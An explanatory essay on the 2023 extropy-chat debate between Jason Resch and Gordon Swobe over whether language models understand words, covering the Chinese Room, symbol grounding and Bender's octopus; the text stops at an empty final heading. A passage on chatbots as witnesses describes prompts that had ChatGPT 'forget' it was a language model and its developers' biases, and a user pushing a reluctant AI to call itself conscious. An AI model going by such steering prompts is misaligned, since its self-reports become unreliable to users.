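# The 2023 extropy-chat debate between Jason Resch and Gordon Swobe on whether language models understand

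## What was the debate about, and where did it come from?

In March and April 2023, members of extropy-chat, a public mailing list, argued about whether large language models understand the words they produce. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Much of the argument was about GPT-4, a model OpenAI had released on 14 March. The main participants were Gordon Swobe and Jason Resch. Swobe held that a model handles only the forms of words and has no access to their referents, the things that words stand for. Resch held that a model can learn what words mean from the patterns in text alone, and that GPT-4 had done so.

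The extropy-chat list came out of the extropian movement, whose adherents look to technology to extend human life and ability. The Extropy Institute named "Intelligent Technology" among its principles, and its *New Mission Statement and Information* dates its e-mail list to 1991. In 2006 the institute's president, Natasha Vita-More, announced on extropy-chat in *Extropy Institute's Future* that the institute had served its mission, and the list continued without it.

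According to Closer to Truth's *Resch's Platonic Functionalism*, Resch is a computer scientist who combines the view that a mind depends on how something works, not what it is made of, with the view that mathematical objects exist independently of anyone's thinking about them. Swobe has defended the philosopher John Searle on the list since at least 2009. By 2025, in *functions are assigned, not intrinsic*, he was arguing that functions and computations exist only relative to a mind that assigns them.

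The main threads of 2023 are listed below with the archive's titles and spellings. The dates come from messages in each thread, and some threads began earlier.

- 18 March: *LLM's cannot be concious*, still active on 23 March
- 22 March: *GPT-4 on the Incommunicability of Qulia*
- 23 March: *Bender's Octopus (re: LLMs like ChatGPT)*, on a thought experiment by the linguist Emily Bender
- 25–26 March: *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics (video interview)*
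- 30 March: *GPT-4 on its inability to solve the symbol grounding problem*, still active on 14 April
- 2 April: *Language models are like mirrors*
- 19–20 April: *LLMs and Computability*
- 23–26 April: *Symbol Grounding*
- 30 April: *ChatGPT the Professor of Understanding*

### The Chinese Room

Swobe took the core of his case from Searle. Searle's immediate target in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) was a group of programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. Given a story about a man who is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, a program of Schank's could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story didn't include that detail. Some researchers concluded that the machine literally understood the story. Searle used "strong AI" for the general claim that a computer with the right program has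 a mind rather than just modeling one. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to the first by shape alone. They then pass in a third batch, with rules for which shapes to hand back. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the symbols he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program". In time he gets so good at following the rules, and they get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories just as well, and he understands those. In Chinese he has everything that a program could give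 a computer, yet he understands nothing. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

The obvious reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know Chinese. This argument is weaker than Searle thought. It shows that the man isn't aware of any understanding of Chinese in himself, but people who make this reply can say that something going on in him understands without his knowing it. Searle's better point is that their only reason for saying so is the quality of the answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

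*Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990) extends Searle's argument from rule books to neural networks, the kind of system that language models are. Searle replaced the room with a gym full of English speakers who do the work of the nodes and connections in a network. Nobody in the gym knows Chinese, and one man could compute step by step whatever the network computes in parallel. So if the argument holds for programs in general, it also holds for GPT-4.

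### Symbols that lead only to symbols

The man in the room is much like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every symbol he looks up is defined by other symbols, so he could learn all the connections between the entries without discovering that one of them stands for horses. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls this the "Dictionary-Go-Round" in his lecture outline *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols get their meaning if each leads only to further symbols. Harnad's answer, which he repeats in *Vector Grounding?*, is that people ground a basic stock of words directly in experience and can then learn others from descriptions. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a sentence. But people can't learn every word this way, because the words in the description need grounding too.

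Members of extropy-chat were already arguing over whether machines could understand in January 2010. Swobe wrote that nobody can get the meaning of a symbol "from looking only at its form". Ben Zaiboc, who believed that machines could understand, replied "Obviously not", conceding the point that Resch would contest in 2023. In *How to ground a symbol* (2010), Zaiboc proposed that a system gives "red" a meaning by linking the word to the states that its own sensors produce in red light. He thought it made no difference whether the system consisted of neurons or of "stones in grooves in a vast desert". He thought machines could have meanings because they could have senses, but GPT-4, as the list members used it, worked from text.

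### Functionalism

Zaiboc's indifference to whether a mind is made of stones or neurons is typical of functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by how it responds to inputs, affects other states and leads to behaviour, not by what it is made of. On this view, if a state in a silicon brain did everything that pain does in a human brain, it would be pain. Resch summarised the idea in 2025 by saying that the mind "is a process, rather than a particular material thing".

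His argument for this, as Closer to Truth reports it, works by eliminating possibilities about a computer emulation of a human brain. The first is that no such emulation is possible, which Resch doubts because all known physical laws are computable. The second is that the emulation would be unconscious, but then consciousness would have no effects, and evolution would not have selected for it. The third is that the emulation would be conscious in a different way from the original, but then a person's experience could fade or change without the person noticing. The remaining possibility is that the emulation would be conscious exactly as the brain is.

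This argument applies to a system that copies everything a brain does, which GPT-4 does not. A functionalist can consistently deny that GPT-4 understands anything if they think predicting text leaves out some of the processes involved in understanding. In 2023, Resch therefore needed more than functionalism to argue that GPT-4 understands.

### The first round, 2009–2010

Swobe's opponent in the earlier round was Stathis Papaioannou, who defended functionalism against him for weeks in a thread called *The symbol grounding problem in strong AI*. Papaioannou complained on 21 December 2009 that Searle's argument assumed what it had to prove. Whether a system with only syntax can have understanding was an open question, he wrote, and "You can't assume that they don't as part of your argument". Syntax here means the form of symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics means what the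 symbols mean. The next day Swobe (2009) devoted a whole message to the charge. He set out Searle's premises and conclusion:

- P1: "Programs are formal (syntactic)." They operate on symbols by their form.
- P2: "Minds have mental contents (semantics)." Thoughts are about things.
- P3: "Syntax is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics." Shuffling forms is not the same as grasping a meaning, and does not guarantee it.
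- C1: Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Swobe defended the argument by going through the premises to show that none of them contains C1. He thought P1 would beg the question if it were worded to mean that programs are formal and cannot have semantics, or that they are "merely and only formal", but it is worded neither way. The premises leave open the possibility that something other than syntax gives programs semantics. He illustrated this with an extra premise, P4, in which Zeus so loved the Extropians that he gave programs semantics. Anyone who accepts P1 to P3 but wants to avoid the conclusion needs a more credible premise in place of P4.

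This defence hurts Swobe's argument more than it helps. If P1 allows programs to have something besides their form, C1 does not follow, because that other thing might suffice for a mind. C1 needs the "merely and only" reading of P1, which Swobe said would make the charge against Searle correct. Searle himself used that reading in 1990, when he wrote that a program "is purely a matter of formal symbol manipulation". On that reading the argument is valid, and it need not be circular if P3 has independent support.

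Within the hour, Papaioannou challenged P3, the premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics. He replied that it might suffice, since all his own brain does is manipulate information "and yet I feel that I understand things". Searle treated P3 as an axiom, he said, but people had once treated it as an axiom that matter could not give rise to understanding. Searle supports P3 in two ways. In the 1990 article he remarks that it is "true by definition" at one level, but this is weak support. Even if syntactic elements have no intrinsic meaning by definition, it remains open whether a large and suitable organisation of them could amount to understanding. His other support is the Chinese Room itself, which relies on the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Papaioannou's counterexample also relies on a disputed assumption, because Searle denies that manipulating information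 is all a brain does. In Searle's view, a brain produces thought through its particular biochemistry, and a simulated brain no more thinks than a simulated stomach digests pizza. Searle's argument is therefore not circular in form, but the two sides are deadlocked over whether P3 is true.

C1 is also narrower than it sounds. Searle expressly denied having tried to prove that a computer cannot think; he claimed that the program alone would not make it think. Papaioannou raised this possibility on 24 December when he asked whether Swobe would object to the theory that a running computer's physical activity, and not its program, gives rise to its mind. He also asked what learning the word "dog" could be, if not associating its sound or shape with an image of a dog. Swobe answered that a person and a computer both make the association, "But only you know about it". Swobe evidently thought that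 knowing a meaning required being conscious of it, not just making the correct associations.

### Replacing the neurons

To get past the deadlock, Papaioannou imagined starting with a brain that everyone agrees has understanding and replacing it piece by piece. Searle already had a reply to programs that simulate brains, which Swobe had posted on 20 December. Searle imagined a man opening and shutting valves in water pipes laid out like the synapses of a Chinese speaker, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The replacement case is harder to dismiss because most of a living brain stays in place.

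Papaioannou supposed that a surgeon replaces Wernicke's area, a region of the brain involved in understanding language, with an artificial substitute. The substitute can be completely mindless, as long as it sends the neighbouring neurons the signals that the original tissue would have sent. Those neurons and the rest of the brain then fire as they would have anyway. The patient reads a sentence, comments on it, is moved by it and writes a poem about it, and he believes that he understands it. If he really understands nothing, neither he nor anyone else could ever detect the lack. Papaioannou asked how Swobe knew that he was not already in that condition. He concluded that duplicating the behaviour of neural tissue also duplicates the experience that goes with it.

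Swobe tried several answers that do not fit together well. On 24 December he suggested that the patient might become "somewhat dim" without losing his grip on reality altogether. Four days later he rejected the set-up, arguing that conscious experience affects how neurons behave, so program-driven neurons without experience "*won't* behave normally". On 6 January 2010 he described a surgeon who installs such neurons to cure a damaged Wernicke's area, finds that the symptoms remain, and operates repeatedly, making matters worse.

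Papaioannou granted that one can consistently deny that the artificial neurons would behave normally. But if no program can reproduce what neurons do, then something in the physics of the brain is not computable, and weak AI is impossible along with strong AI. Searle could not accept that, because he had written that the brain's operations "can be simulated on a digital computer" just as the weather can. The physicist Roger Penrose does reject both kinds of AI, because he thinks the brain depends on uncomputable physics, for which Papaioannou saw no evidence. If Penrose is right, then computationalism, the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, is false. Functionalism could still be true, since an artificial neuron with some uncomputable part could still do a neuron's job.

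Papaioannou found and posted a passage from Searle's 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that takes a different position from Swobe's. Searle imagines silicon chips gradually replacing a patient's brain without changing his behaviour. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient is going blind and wants to cry out, but he hears his own voice say that he sees something red. Papaioannou objected that such a patient would have to be thinking with something other than his brain. This is a good objection, because the patient's remaining neurons receive the same signals and fire as before, so nothing in them could correspond to the new thought that he is going blind. Searle could instead suppose that the patient goes blind without noticing, but that raises Papaioannou's question of how anyone knows they are not blind now.

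Papaioannou had the stronger argument in this exchange, but it concerns a part that matches brain tissue signal for signal, inside a person with eyes, ears and a past. GPT-4 doesn't match any part of a brain. Someone could accept every step of the replacement argument and still doubt that a system trained on text knows what "horse" means. Swobe's objection about referents was of this more modest kind, so even if he lost the argument about neurons, that did not settle the 2023 debate.

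### A system that list members could question

Swobe had complained in December 2009 that artificial neurons were so speculative that "we cannot prove anything whatsoever with them". He had a point, because the room, the pipes and the neurons were all imaginary and each side could stipulate how they would behave. By March 2023 anyone on the list could use a program that answered questions in fluent English. On 22 March Resch asked GPT-4 why people cannot communicate their qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as how red looks, and posted the answer, calling it "quite insightful". On 30 March Swobe asked it why it matters that ChatGPT can only simulate a solution to the symbol grounding problem, and how this leaves it worse off than humans. He posted its answer, a list of shortcomings.

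Chatbots' answers about whether language models understand are weak evidence. For the thread of 30 April, Swobe steered ChatGPT toward the answer he wanted by instructing it to play the world's most renowned professor of the subject and to leave out the other side of any argument. He then asked whether language models can understand words, and it answered "No". Ten days earlier, he had asked GPT-4 whether such models build internal models of the world, meaning structures that mirror how things are related and are used for prediction. That answer began with "Yes", which supported Resch's side. In the *Symbol Grounding* thread, Zaiboc suspected that chatbots' disclaimers about their own awareness were scripted. A system that learns from human writing tends to reproduce the opinions in it, and a developer's further training can favour some of those opinions over others.

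Performance was better evidence, because anyone on the list could now give GPT-4 a task that a system with no access to what words refer to ought to fail, and see whether it did.

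## Why did Swobe hold that language models do not know what their words mean?

Swobe did not expect GPT-4 to fail such tasks. On 24 March Swobe wrote that nobody, "least of all me", doubted it would do amazing things. He expected language models to surpass humans eventually in what he preferred to call "apparent intelligence". Two days later he granted Resch that they build internal models of reality, though he objected to calling these models "mental". What he denied was that a language model could know what it was saying. His argument runs as follows:

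1. A word gets its meaning from its referent.
2. Developers train a language model only on the forms of words.
3. So the model has no access to referents, and therefore no access to meanings.

Swobe explained his view most clearly on 13 April, in a reply to Giovanni Santostasi, another list member. He wrote that a referent is whatever a word stands for, whether an object that someone perceives or imagines or an abstract idea. People understand each other because speaker and listener both have access to roughly the same referents. A model, he argued, has only the words, which from its perspective are "empty, meaningless symbols". He considered the first step of this argument "more like an observation" than an argument.

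Santostasi attacked that step. He pointed out that apples come in 7,500 cultivars of different sizes and colours, that there is a company called Apple, and that words like "love" and "dragon" have no physical referents. Swobe's definition already covers love and dragons, since it lets a referent be an idea or something imagined. But if having the idea of a dragon is enough for access to the referent of "dragon", that access doesn't require a physical dragon. Most people get the idea from stories, so Swobe has to show that a model can't do the same.

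Words for real things raise a similar difficulty. Nobody alive has met Julius Caesar, and everyone who knows whom the name stands for learned it from words or pictures. So Swobe can't require direct access to the referent of every word. He needs Harnad's version of the requirement, which calls for experience only with the referents of a basic stock of words. That version still counts against a model trained only on text, because such a model has learned no words from experience.

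Stuart LaForge objected that meanings are arbitrary and keep changing. "Terrific", LaForge noted, once referred to something horrible and now refers to something wonderful. This is true, but it doesn't weaken Swobe's argument, because LaForge described the change by naming the old referent and the new one.

A more serious challenge appeared in *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), the magazine article from which Swobe took the octopus story. The article profiled Emily Bender and contrasted her views with those of Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford. Manning holds that describing the contexts in which a word appears gives its meaning. If he is right, a model trained on text has what it needs to know what words mean. Weil reports that until recently linguists and philosophers agreed with Bender that meaning needs referents, and that Manning, when asked to define meaning,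 admitted that he found it difficult. His view is therefore far from established, but Swobe's argument also begins with a theory of meaning that needs defending.

### The octopus

Bender and Alexander Koller, also a computational linguist, published the octopus story in 2020. Swobe posted Weil's retelling on 23 March, with "[ChatGPT]" inserted after the word "octopus". Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will answer A, and it starts answering in B's place. A suspects nothing until a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help her, and A discovers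 the fraud.

Resch thought that Bender must be "totally unaware" of what GPT-4 could do. As a prediction about chatbots, the story has failed. Anyone who types A's message into a chatbot in 2026 gets sensible advice about bears. This is a weak test, because the web is full of advice about bears, while the octopus had only overheard two people chatting. Repairing software is a harder test. Models in 2026 routinely find and fix faults in programs that were not in their training data, and running the programs shows whether the repairs work. This success shows that a system that began by predicting text can go on to handle novel practical requests, though not what it could do with text alone, since these models were also trained on images and practised carrying out tasks.

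Swobe gave up the prediction almost at once, writing by 24 March that Bender meant such models "don't know the meanings of any words whatsoever", not that ChatGPT couldn't produce sensible sentences about sticks and bears. The next day Swobe called it a mistake to have introduced her through the octopus example, because readers easily misinterpret it without the rest of her thesis.

One can drop the prediction and keep the claim about meaning. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* similarly argues that models lack the intentions that meaning requires, but that people can still get true beliefs and even knowledge from what they produce. Dropping the prediction weakens the octopus story, however. In Weil's retelling, the octopus fails because it lacks referents ("How could it succeed?"). If it could have given A good advice without them, A would never have found anything wrong, and the story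 would give neither her nor anyone else a reason to think that something was missing. It would then rest on the same intuition as the Chinese Room.

### First contact and the Rosetta Stone

To illustrate how understanding begins, Swobe also used a comparison to first contact in science fiction, which he credited to list member Adrian Tymes. In Swobe's telling, Kirk and Spock from *Star Trek* land on a planet with intelligent life. Spock points to himself and says "Spock". Kirk points to a rock and says "rock", and the alien points to it and says "fwerasa". From a few such pairs they can work towards translation. If they never landed and only exchanged digital radio signals with the planet, Swobe wrote, the signals would be "all noise" and no communication would be possible.

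That is too strong. Santostasi asked a chatbot how two beings could communicate if they shared no objects and not even the same laws of physics. In its example, they trade strings of ones and zeros, starting with repeating patterns and moving on to runs of increasing length. The chatbot concluded that the two now had a basic understanding of each other's abilities, which somewhat overstates what the exchange shows. Still, a run of five pulses is five of something, so a signal can present a number without anyone pointing at anything. Moving from numbers to physical objects such as rocks is much harder, and the chatbot gave no example of it.

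On 26 March Swobe put the same difficulty another way. Resch had asked why a model couldn't learn from words that occur together, as a child learns from words and objects that occur together. Swobe replied that the other words have no meanings for the model either, and "there is no Rosetta Stone". The stone carries the same text in Greek and Egyptian, which let scholars who knew Greek work out the hieroglyphs. *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the value of such a key with an imaginary encyclopaedia, a detailed account of the world in Linear A, a script that nobody can read. The encyclopaedia would be nearly useless alone, but a short text in both Linear A and English would make all of it readable.

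People have sometimes deciphered scripts without a key. Another chatbot answer, which Santostasi posted on 25 March, gave the example of Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece and Crete that Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952. Ventris had no bilingual text, but he knew ancient Greek, which turned out to be the language of the tablets, and he already knew what sheep and chariots were. A language model starts training with neither a language nor any experience of such things, and its one advantage over Ventris is that it has vastly more text.

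### Photographs and ones and zeros

The second step of Swobe's argument was already out of date for GPT-4. Resch mentioned on 25 March that OpenAI had trained the model on images after an early version trained purely on text. Swobe had anticipated this objection the day before, writing that photographs would not help because the human operator sees the picture while the bot "sees only 1s and 0s". He argued that the bot can detect a colour by its wavelength without seeing the colour, and that the same goes for shapes.

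If a model has no access to an apple because the picture arrives in code, then people have no access to one either. Light from an apple stops at the retina, where cells turn it into electrical signals, and the rest of the brain works with those. Resch made this point about children, saying that a child who hears a word while looking at an object gets "just a statistical co-occurrence of ungrounded sensory inputs". He had earlier described both a dictionary and a record of nerve impulses as "a big file of 1s and 0s", and Santostasi later added that the brain's own language is a code of electrical spikes.

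Resch's comparison leaves out a difference between pictures and words. The numbers in a photograph depend on the apple, so a larger or greener apple produces different numbers, while the letters of the word "apple" stay the same. A photograph therefore carries information about its object in a way that the word does not, even if a computer stores both as ones and zeros. Tymes had allowed for this on 23 March, when he wrote that referents "are themselves data", so a data set could include them. He understood the claim about missing referents to concern only pure language models. Swobe had borrowed Tymes's analogy but did not share his view of data.

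Santostasi answered the message about photographs by asking a chatbot for a study of "building a language without physical referents" and pasting its reply. The reply described the Talking Heads experiment, which Luc Steels and his colleagues ran in the late 1990s. Two robots with cameras started with no vocabulary. They pointed at objects around them, exchanged signals about what their cameras picked up, and developed shared words for properties such as colour and shape. The experiment is a poor example of language without referents, because the robots had cameras, as the chatbot's reply acknowledged, and did what Kirk and Spock do on the planet.

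The experiment would have been a much stronger objection to what Swobe had just written about photographs. The robots, too, had only digital data from their cameras, and they still came to agree on which words went with which objects. Swobe would have had to say that the words meant nothing to the robots even though they had pointed at the things the words stood for.

Swobe's other examples suggest that he did not think contact with the things words refer to was enough for understanding. On 26 March he granted that the automatic wipers on his car "understand" how to clear the rain, but only in scare quotes. The wipers respond to actual rain, so a lack of contact with it can't be why he denied them literal understanding. He likewise wrote that his pocket calculator "understands" how to do mathematics but does not consciously hold the meaning of its calculations in mind. He asked how a language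 model could know anything more than his calculator knows the rules of mathematics or his watch knows the time.

Resch agreed that a calculator does not understand mathematics, and said that if it understood anything, it would be little more than which keys someone had pressed. He thought that a language model differed because its many layers of processing build up to high-level interpretations. He also asked how a human brain could know anything if a neuron doesn't know how to count. A calculator does show that a machine can give correct answers without understanding them. But it answers one narrow kind of question, and it can't explain an answer or notice that a problem makes no sense. Swobe needed a reason to think that these further abilities make no difference to whether a machine understands.

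Swobe thought that understanding requires consciousness, which he found missing in the calculator, the wipers and a bot that registers a colour without seeing it. His argument about ones and zeros therefore doesn't apply to human vision, because people consciously see colours. But the argument from referents then supports his conclusion about models with cameras only if he adds the premise that such models are not conscious, and none of its three steps supports that premise.

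### Chatbots as witnesses

Swobe also cited the models' own output as evidence. On 30 March he posted an answer from GPT-4 that listed a lack of true understanding, difficulty with context, an inability to learn from the senses, an absence of common sense and limited creativity. His prompt had assumed the main point, since it asked about the significance of "the fact that ChatGPT cannot solve the symbol grounding problem". Two weeks later he wrote that GPT-4 "understands" that it lacks access to referents and is perfectly "honest" about it.

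He needed those inverted commas because, if he was right, GPT-4 did not know what "I do not understand" means and could not have been confessing to anything. On 2 April he gave a better reason for taking its answer seriously: GPT-4 had presumably processed most of the literature on AI, linguistics and philosophy. But then its answer has only the authority of the people who wrote that literature. They disagree, as Bender and Manning do, and a leading question can elicit only one side's view.

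Resch replied with his own interview of a chatbot labelled "LaMDA c.ai", after a Google language model. The chatbot said that it understood the meanings of words because a human operator had given it a database of common English words and their meanings, but language models do not learn this way. When Resch asked how it could know what a tree was after seeing only words, it answered that it had seen trees in photographs and films. It also said that many studies had proved AI can be conscious, although no study had done so.

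The stories about the database and the films would have hurt Resch's case if they had been true, because a system with a ready-made list of meanings and a supply of films has not learned meaning from text alone. The chatbot also answered that solving the symbol grounding problem requires defining words "in terms of the world around them", which is close to Swobe's view. Resch's only comment was "Q.E.D." He may have meant only that a chatbot can be found to support either side, which the interview does show.

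On 30 April, Swobe used a more elaborate prompt to have ChatGPT answer as a professor. He told it to forget that it was a language model and to forget any biases its developers had introduced. A prompt cannot make a model do this, because it changes the text the model has to continue, not what training has done to the network. Swobe's prompt could still create a character, and ChatGPT wrote the kind of thing such a professor might say. Asked whether dogs understand words, the professor answered "Unknown", although dogs have access to referents such as balls and dinners. Swobe then asked whether the inability to access referents "is one reason language models do not understand words". The professor agreed, and agreed again when Swobe asked the same about grounding.

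On 23 April a member posting as AI-Whisperer told the list about convincing "a very reluctant AI" that it was at least a bit conscious. This prompted Zaiboc's remark that the disclaimers were "maybe not fully scripted, but certainly 'guided'", and that nobody outside the company could check. He may well have been right, but a forced denial is not evidence that the model is conscious. A developer could just as well train a model to say it is conscious, and a persistent user can also push it to say so.

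Resch responded with a newsletter about open models, including Dolly 2.0, whose makers had released its training data and code. Outsiders can at least search such a model's training examples for the disclaimers. Even if they found none, the model's output would not be neutral evidence, because it would still have learned from human writing.

Some of what chatbots wrote about themselves could be checked. On 20 April Swobe called GPT-4 "a good source of information about language models" and posted its account of how they work. The account described a network with encoder layers, which process the input, and decoder layers, which produce the output. The original design for this type of network had both, but OpenAI built its GPT models without the encoder. GPT-4 had evidently produced a textbook description of language models in general, and there is little reason to think its remarks about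 understanding drew on any special knowledge of itself.

Santostasi told Swobe that he had a preconceived idea and was using GPT-4 to confirm it. This was fair, although Santostasi had found the Talking Heads robots in much the same way. He recommended giving GPT-4 a task instead, and posted code it had written to draw an apple, as a red circle, and a pear. GPT-4 described the pear as narrower at the top and wider at the bottom, and Santostasi took this as a sign that it made sense of the difference between the two fruits. But the pear that the code draws looks more like a leaf. Its body is 70 units tall and 20 wide, comes to a point at both ends, and is widest slightly above the middle.

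## How did Resch argue that meaning can be learned from text alone?

Resch made his fullest case on 25 and 26 March, after Swobe posted a podcast interview with Bender, Gradient Dissent's *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*. Resch answered the interview in eight points, then wrote a longer message after Swobe replied. He agreed with Swobe that nobody can tell what a word means from the word alone. But he thought that each example of how people use a word narrows down its possible meanings, and that with enough examples a reader can work out what it means.

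### Levels of description

In the interview, Bender asked the host, Lukas Biewald, to imagine looking at pages of Cherokee, which he can't read. She said people who know English can't help seeing the meaning of English text, so an unfamiliar script gives them a better idea of what a language model has to work with. This reminded Resch of the Chinese Room, and he thought the mistake in both arguments was to consider a system only at its lowest level. Anything a computer does is "symbol manipulation" when described at that level, and so is anything that neurons or atoms do. Describing a brain as cells exchanging pulses also leaves out understanding, but people don't conclude from this that brains don't understand.

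This is a good reply to the argument that a system can't understand because it manipulates symbols, but it doesn't show that any particular system does understand. A spreadsheet can also be described at a higher level, as containing a budget and a forecast, yet it understands neither. Searle, who credited thought to the brain's biochemistry, would also reject the comparison with neurons. Resch still had to explain what happens at the higher levels of a language model that amounts to understanding.

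Resch began by explaining that the lowest layer of an image-recognition network detects edges, and later layers detect shapes, then parts, then whole objects. He suggested that a language model works similarly, with successive layers for tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), words, phrases, sentences and paragraphs. In fact, every layer processes every token and no layer is set aside for paragraphs, but later layers do put together things that are missing from the first. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fed one model the names of thousands of places and historical figures. The model received 97% of the names as more than one token, so it had to use its later layers to identify the place or person.

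The comparison with images supports Resch's argument less than it seems to. A cat's appearance shapes how it looks in a photograph, so a layer that detects whiskers has detected part of a cat. The word "cat" doesn't depend on the animal in this way, so a layer that detects larger patterns in text is still detecting only patterns in text. Swobe could accept all of this without accepting that the model knows what a cat is.

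### Chess and wisdom

Swobe accepted that complicated things can emerge from simple ones, as a grandmaster's strategies follow from the rules of chess. But he thought that strings of characters don't contain "the seeds of their meanings", since different languages use different strings for the same thing. Resch replied with the example of AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that started with the rules of chess and no advice about strategy. By playing against itself, it discovered the common openings within hours and eventually played better than any human. Resch said that if AlphaZero did not understand chess, then he didn't know what Swobe meant by "understand".

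AlphaZero shows that a network can start from bare rules and gain knowledge that nobody put into it. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because its rules fully define a bishop. Any piece that moves and captures like a bishop is a bishop, whether it is made of ivory or data. The word "cat", however, refers to something that exists apart from the rules for using the word. AlphaZero also learned from the results of its own moves, whereas a model trained to predict text learns only from what people wrote.

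A language model that plays chess is a better example for Resch's argument. He argued that the model must keep track of the board internally, because a game soon reaches new positions that it can't have memorised. Later research supports him. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which networks trained on games of chess or Othello developed internal representations of the board.

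Resch's other example was the word "wisdom". He wrote that nobody learned it by having someone point at a thing and say "that's wisdom". People hear the word alongside wise remarks and infer its meaning. He went too far in adding that no example of wisdom is ever available to the senses, since a child can watch a grandmother settle a quarrel. But he was right that people learn many words mainly from other words, as with Harnad's "zebra". Someone who learns "wisdom" already knows many simpler words and has met people who made good and bad decisions, so the example doesn't explain how a learner could acquire its first words.

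### Cats and turkeys

Resch thought this was Swobe's strongest point. Asked how understanding could start from zero, he admitted "I don't know" and offered a guess based on the kind of sentences in children's books. Suppose a learner who knows none of the words reads that cats, dogs and turkeys are animals, that cats and dogs are mammals, that a turkey is a bird, and that cats have ears and whiskers.

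The learner can already sort these words into classes. Everything called a mammal in the text is also called an animal, but a turkey is called an animal and never a mammal. The learner can therefore guess that mammals are one kind of animal and that birds are another, though the turkey is its only evidence for the second guess. It can then use these classes to infer things that aren't in the text. If it later reads that mammals nurse their young and that most birds fly, it can infer that cats nurse their young and that turkeys probably fly.

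Resch also wrote that the learner would know that turkeys don't have ears. The learner could only guess this from his sentences, which mention ears for cats but not for turkeys. The guess would be wrong, because turkeys have ear openings on the sides of their heads. A learner with more text could correct this mistake.

Resch acknowledged that at this stage the learner doesn't know what a cat or a turkey is. It couldn't even tell that the text is about animals. Suppose that "cat" meant hatchback, "dog" meant saloon, "turkey" meant canoe, "mammal" meant car, "bird" meant boat and "animal" meant vehicle, and that "ears" and "whiskers" meant doors and wipers. Every sentence except the one about nursing would still be true. That one rules out this reading, since no car nurses its young, and each further sentence rules out others. Given a whole library, perhaps only the correct reading would fit.

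That would be enough for reference if a word refers to whatever fits the statements people make with it. People refer to Julius Caesar in much this way. But they understand the descriptions of Caesar because they know what a man, a knife and a murder are, while the learner has only more words. Ruling out the hatchback also depended on knowing that cars don't nurse their young. So Resch's example makes it plausible that text could determine what "cat" refers to, but it is less clear that a learner with only text would know what a cat is.

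In April, Santostasi took a more radical position, writing that "referents are not necessary for meaning and language". He argued that an apple is itself a bundle of relationships. People recognise one by its roundness, its symmetry, the indent on top, and its size and weight compared with other things. Apples and pears differ in shape, and one can describe the difference without either fruit at hand.

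Even if Santostasi is right about apples, the relation between an apple and a hand differs from the relation between the words "apple" and "hand". A person can compare an apple with their hand by picking it up, while a text-trained model learns what people have written about the comparison. His argument works better for shapes than for apples, which also have a taste and a smell. Someone who understands that a circle is the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre has missed nothing about what a circle is. Santostasi added that the fruits could be "made up objects in a fictional world", but this weakens his argument, because if the same description would fit imaginary fruit equally well, something else must make it a description of real apples.

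### The Thai library

Bender gave Biewald a harder version of the Cherokee example. She asked whether he could learn Thai in a huge library that had only books in Thai and no bilingual dictionaries. He thought he could, but had no answer when she asked how he would start. She suggested finding an illustrated encyclopaedia, or a book whose cover showed that it was a translation of *Curious George*. Both would bring in something from outside the text. She said that form alone would not provide the meaning.

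Resch replied that the Thai books must contain information that a reader could discover, because a program can compress them. If the library held 1,000 gigabytes of text, he said, WinZip might reduce it to 200. It could do that only by exploiting patterns in the text, and a program that found deeper patterns could reduce it further. He saw all understanding as a kind of compression. The laws of physics, for example, sum up a vast number of observations in a few equations.

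A language model that predicts text well can also compress it well. If a model gives the next word a probability of *p*, an ideal code can store that word in −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. This number of bits is called the word's surprisal, and developers train language models to make it as small as possible on average.

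But text can be compressible without meaning anything. A file that repeats "ab" a million times compresses extremely well but isn't about anything, and WinZip can compress Thai text without understanding it. Resch's argument depends on his further claim that the best compressors work by building a small model of reality. This is plausible, because a program that has learned to add can store a book of sums in far less space than one that lists every answer. Similarly, a program that has learned how falling objects behave can better predict stories in which someone drops a glass.

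Swobe asked how anyone could know what the patterns mean without a Thai–English dictionary. Resch agreed that there was no Rosetta Stone and said that one isn't needed to find patterns and build models that predict text. That is true, but it doesn't answer the question. He came closest to answering it when he said that the model's reality is "a world of ideas" and not a world of sights and sounds like ours. On 25 March Santostasi had posted a chatbot's list of what a computer could learn from the Thai books. The list included some grammar, groups of words that appear in similar contexts, and a network of synonyms and opposites, but everything on it related Thai words to other Thai words.

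Numbers are an exception, as they were in Santostasi's exchange of pulses. Page numbers run in the same order through every book, so a language model could learn the numerals from them and then work out the signs for addition and subtraction. It still isn't clear how the model would go on to learn the meanings of words for physical things, such as mangoes.

### Signals from the senses

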